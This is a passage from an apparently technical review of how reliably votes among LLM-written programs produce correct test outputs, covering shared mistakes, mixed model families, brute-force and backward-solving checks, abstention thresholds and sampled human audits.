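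The form of the reward affects how much damage a wrong expected output does. In *X-Coder*, a program's reward is the fraction of tests it passes, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, one wrong test shifts the score slightly instead of turning a pass into a failure. Training also compares eight programs for the same problem, and if all eight fail the wrong test, the shift cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the expected output came from a shared mistake and only some of the eight programs make that mistake. A program that makes it can then pass 20 tests out of 20 while a correct one passes 19, and training favors the incorrect program. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

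*Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes a vote on the structure of programs without running them. Programs count as the same if they differ only in names, comments and layout, and training rewards similarity to a program from the largest group. This makes the vote even weaker evidence of correctness, because correct programs that use different algorithms fall into separate groups, while copies of one wrong program are counted together. Yang and colleagues wanted models to cope better with badly worded requests, and they report consistent improvements. They warn that a vote may reinforce a misreading if the wording misleads the model, so their method has the model correct the request before it writes the programs.

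### Using several model families

A remedy for shared mistakes has to make the programs fail on different inputs or add information from outside them, and drawing more samples from the same model does neither.

Using several model families helps somewhat. Wu and colleagues replaced two of four DeepSeek-R1 programs with programs from Qwen3-235B, and the accuracy of the voted outputs rose from 89.9 to 92.6 percent, which is about a quarter fewer errors. Some of this improvement may have come from Qwen's programs being more accurate. Doubling the mixed group to eight programs added only 0.4 points. Four DeepSeek-R1 programs had reached 94.4 percent in the earlier test, so the figures are comparable only within each test. Nogueira and colleagues also found that mixing models raised the benefit of voting but left it below half of what independent failures would allow.

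Even ten models can share a wrong answer. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) had ten models from five families write and repair programs, then compared rules for choosing among the results. Rules that favored programs resembling the rest selected common mistakes, a problem they call the "popularity trap". Choosing programs that differed from one another worked much better, and achieved up to 95 percent of what a perfect choice would have. However, that rule selects several candidates and succeeds if any of them passes the tests, so it still needs an oracle and can't replace one.

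### Slow programs that search every possibility

A more promising way to make the programs fail differently is to have one of them solve the problem by brute force. That program tries every possibility on small inputs, so it needs no clever algorithm and has fewer places for a subtle mistake.

For example, Ron and colleagues found that 18 of the 48 agents' programs used the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle around them. A brute-force program could try many possible centers on a fine grid and check whether any of them is within the given radius of all three points. In the earlier example with a limit of 6, it would find such a center and correctly report that the points fit. The grid search follows the specification's wording directly and doesn't depend on choosing the right circle to calculate, but it can be wrong when the points only just fit.

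*Evaluating Code Generation of LLMs in Advanced Computer Science Problems* (2025) used an exhaustive search to check programs for a problem about boxes. GitHub Copilot's program was right on 75.4 percent of 1,000 random inputs. The search exposed the program's fault, but this result doesn't show how often a model that wrote both the search and the fast program would make the same mistake in both.

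A brute-force program is too slow for large inputs, so it can't supply expected outputs for the tests on which programs run out of time or memory. It also doesn't correct a misread requirement. A model that treats every fourth year as a leap year will make the same mistake in the brute-force program.

### Checking properties or solving the problem backward

Another option is to check whether an output has the properties that the specification requires. This works well if a person writes the check or the property is simple. When a model writes the check, it may share the programs' mistakes or be too lenient to catch them. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes a method in which solutions and tests written by models validate one another. It groups solutions that pass exactly the same tests and gives each group the score

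(number of tests passed) × √(number of solutions in the group).

Each group of solutions is scored by multiplying the square root of its size by the number of tests it passes. Nine solutions that pass 10 tests score 30, and four solutions that pass 16 tests score 32, so a smaller group can win if it passes more tests. But if the same misreading appears in both the solutions and the tests, it increases both factors for the group that contains it.

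Dai and colleagues found examples of both problems. In one task, a valid selection had to include at least as many black balls as white. GPT-4o's program always took equal numbers of each, and the check it wrote separately made the same mistake, so it accepted the wrong output. For the problem with the forgotten counter, the model usually wrote a check that accepted both correct and incorrect programs. Among checks that at least one program satisfied, 15 percent failed to separate a correct program from an incorrect one.

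Their alternative is to have the model solve a related problem that needs a different algorithm, such as working backward from the output to the input. Suppose a program takes two inputs and returns one output. A second program takes the first input and the output, and lists every value of the second input that would produce that output. If the two programs are consistent on all the test inputs, the method counts this as evidence that both are correct. In terms of Littlewood and Miller's model, the aim is a second method whose hard inputs are different from those of the first.

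Programs that showed this kind of agreement were about 16 percentage points more likely to be correct than programs that passed the best alternative check. Translating the problem into Chinese and solving it again hardly helped, because the model made the same mistakes in both languages. Solving the problem backward used about five times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a simple vote.

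The method also failed in predictable ways. About 17 percent of its failures came from the same error in both programs, often because the model had built its backward solution from the forward one. A misconception can survive even when the two programs share no code, as in the leap-year example. A program that ignores the exception for centuries lists 100 leap years from 1601 to 2000 instead of 97, and this list is consistent with version A.

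### Refusing to answer

Abstaining when programs disagree removes the cases in which disagreement reveals a problem, but the programs' failures remain just as correlated. This is still useful when the alternative is to accept the most common output regardless. In the work of Dai and colleagues, the strongest of the simpler methods accepted an output only if at least half of the programs produced it. Solving the problem backward was about 7 percentage points more accurate on the problems it answered, and could sometimes identify a correct program that only 7 percent of the samples matched.

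The rule was less reliable on problems with several correct answers. On 31 such problems, only 12.5 percent of the DeepSeek-V3 programs it accepted were correct. Correct programs can give different outputs on these problems, so a group large enough to pass the threshold may well share a mistake.

The right threshold depends on how harmful a wrong test is compared with a missing one. In Case B, requiring 23 of 25 programs to agree accepts 89 percent of inputs, and 1.1 percent of the accepted outputs are wrong. Requiring all 25 to agree lowers the error rate to 0.07 percent but discards nearly half of the inputs. A developer can use the votes alone to calculate how many inputs each rule would discard, but needs an oracle for at least some of the accepted outputs to estimate how many are wrong.

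### Checking a sample of the unanimous cases

People can serve as that oracle if they check a random sample of the outputs on which all the programs agreed. Reviewing disagreements finds more faults per hour, but it misses the mistakes that the programs share. If 3.9 percent of unanimous outputs are wrong, as with five programs in Case B, a random sample of 100 has a 98 percent chance of including at least one wrong output. If reviewers check 300 and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent are wrong.

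This confidence holds only if the 300 cases are independent. Mistakes cluster by problem, so 20 test inputs for each of 15 problems provide little more evidence than 15 independent checks. Reviewers should therefore take one input from each of 300 problems. They should also work out the answer from the specification before looking at the voted output, since a plausible wrong answer could lead them to misread the specification in the same way.

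Sampling measures the error rate but doesn't lower it unless the reviewers also look for the cause of each mistake. The audit by Wu and colleagues gave an error rate for the whole collection and traced nearly all the wrong outputs to a single defect, which a simple automatic filter could then remove.
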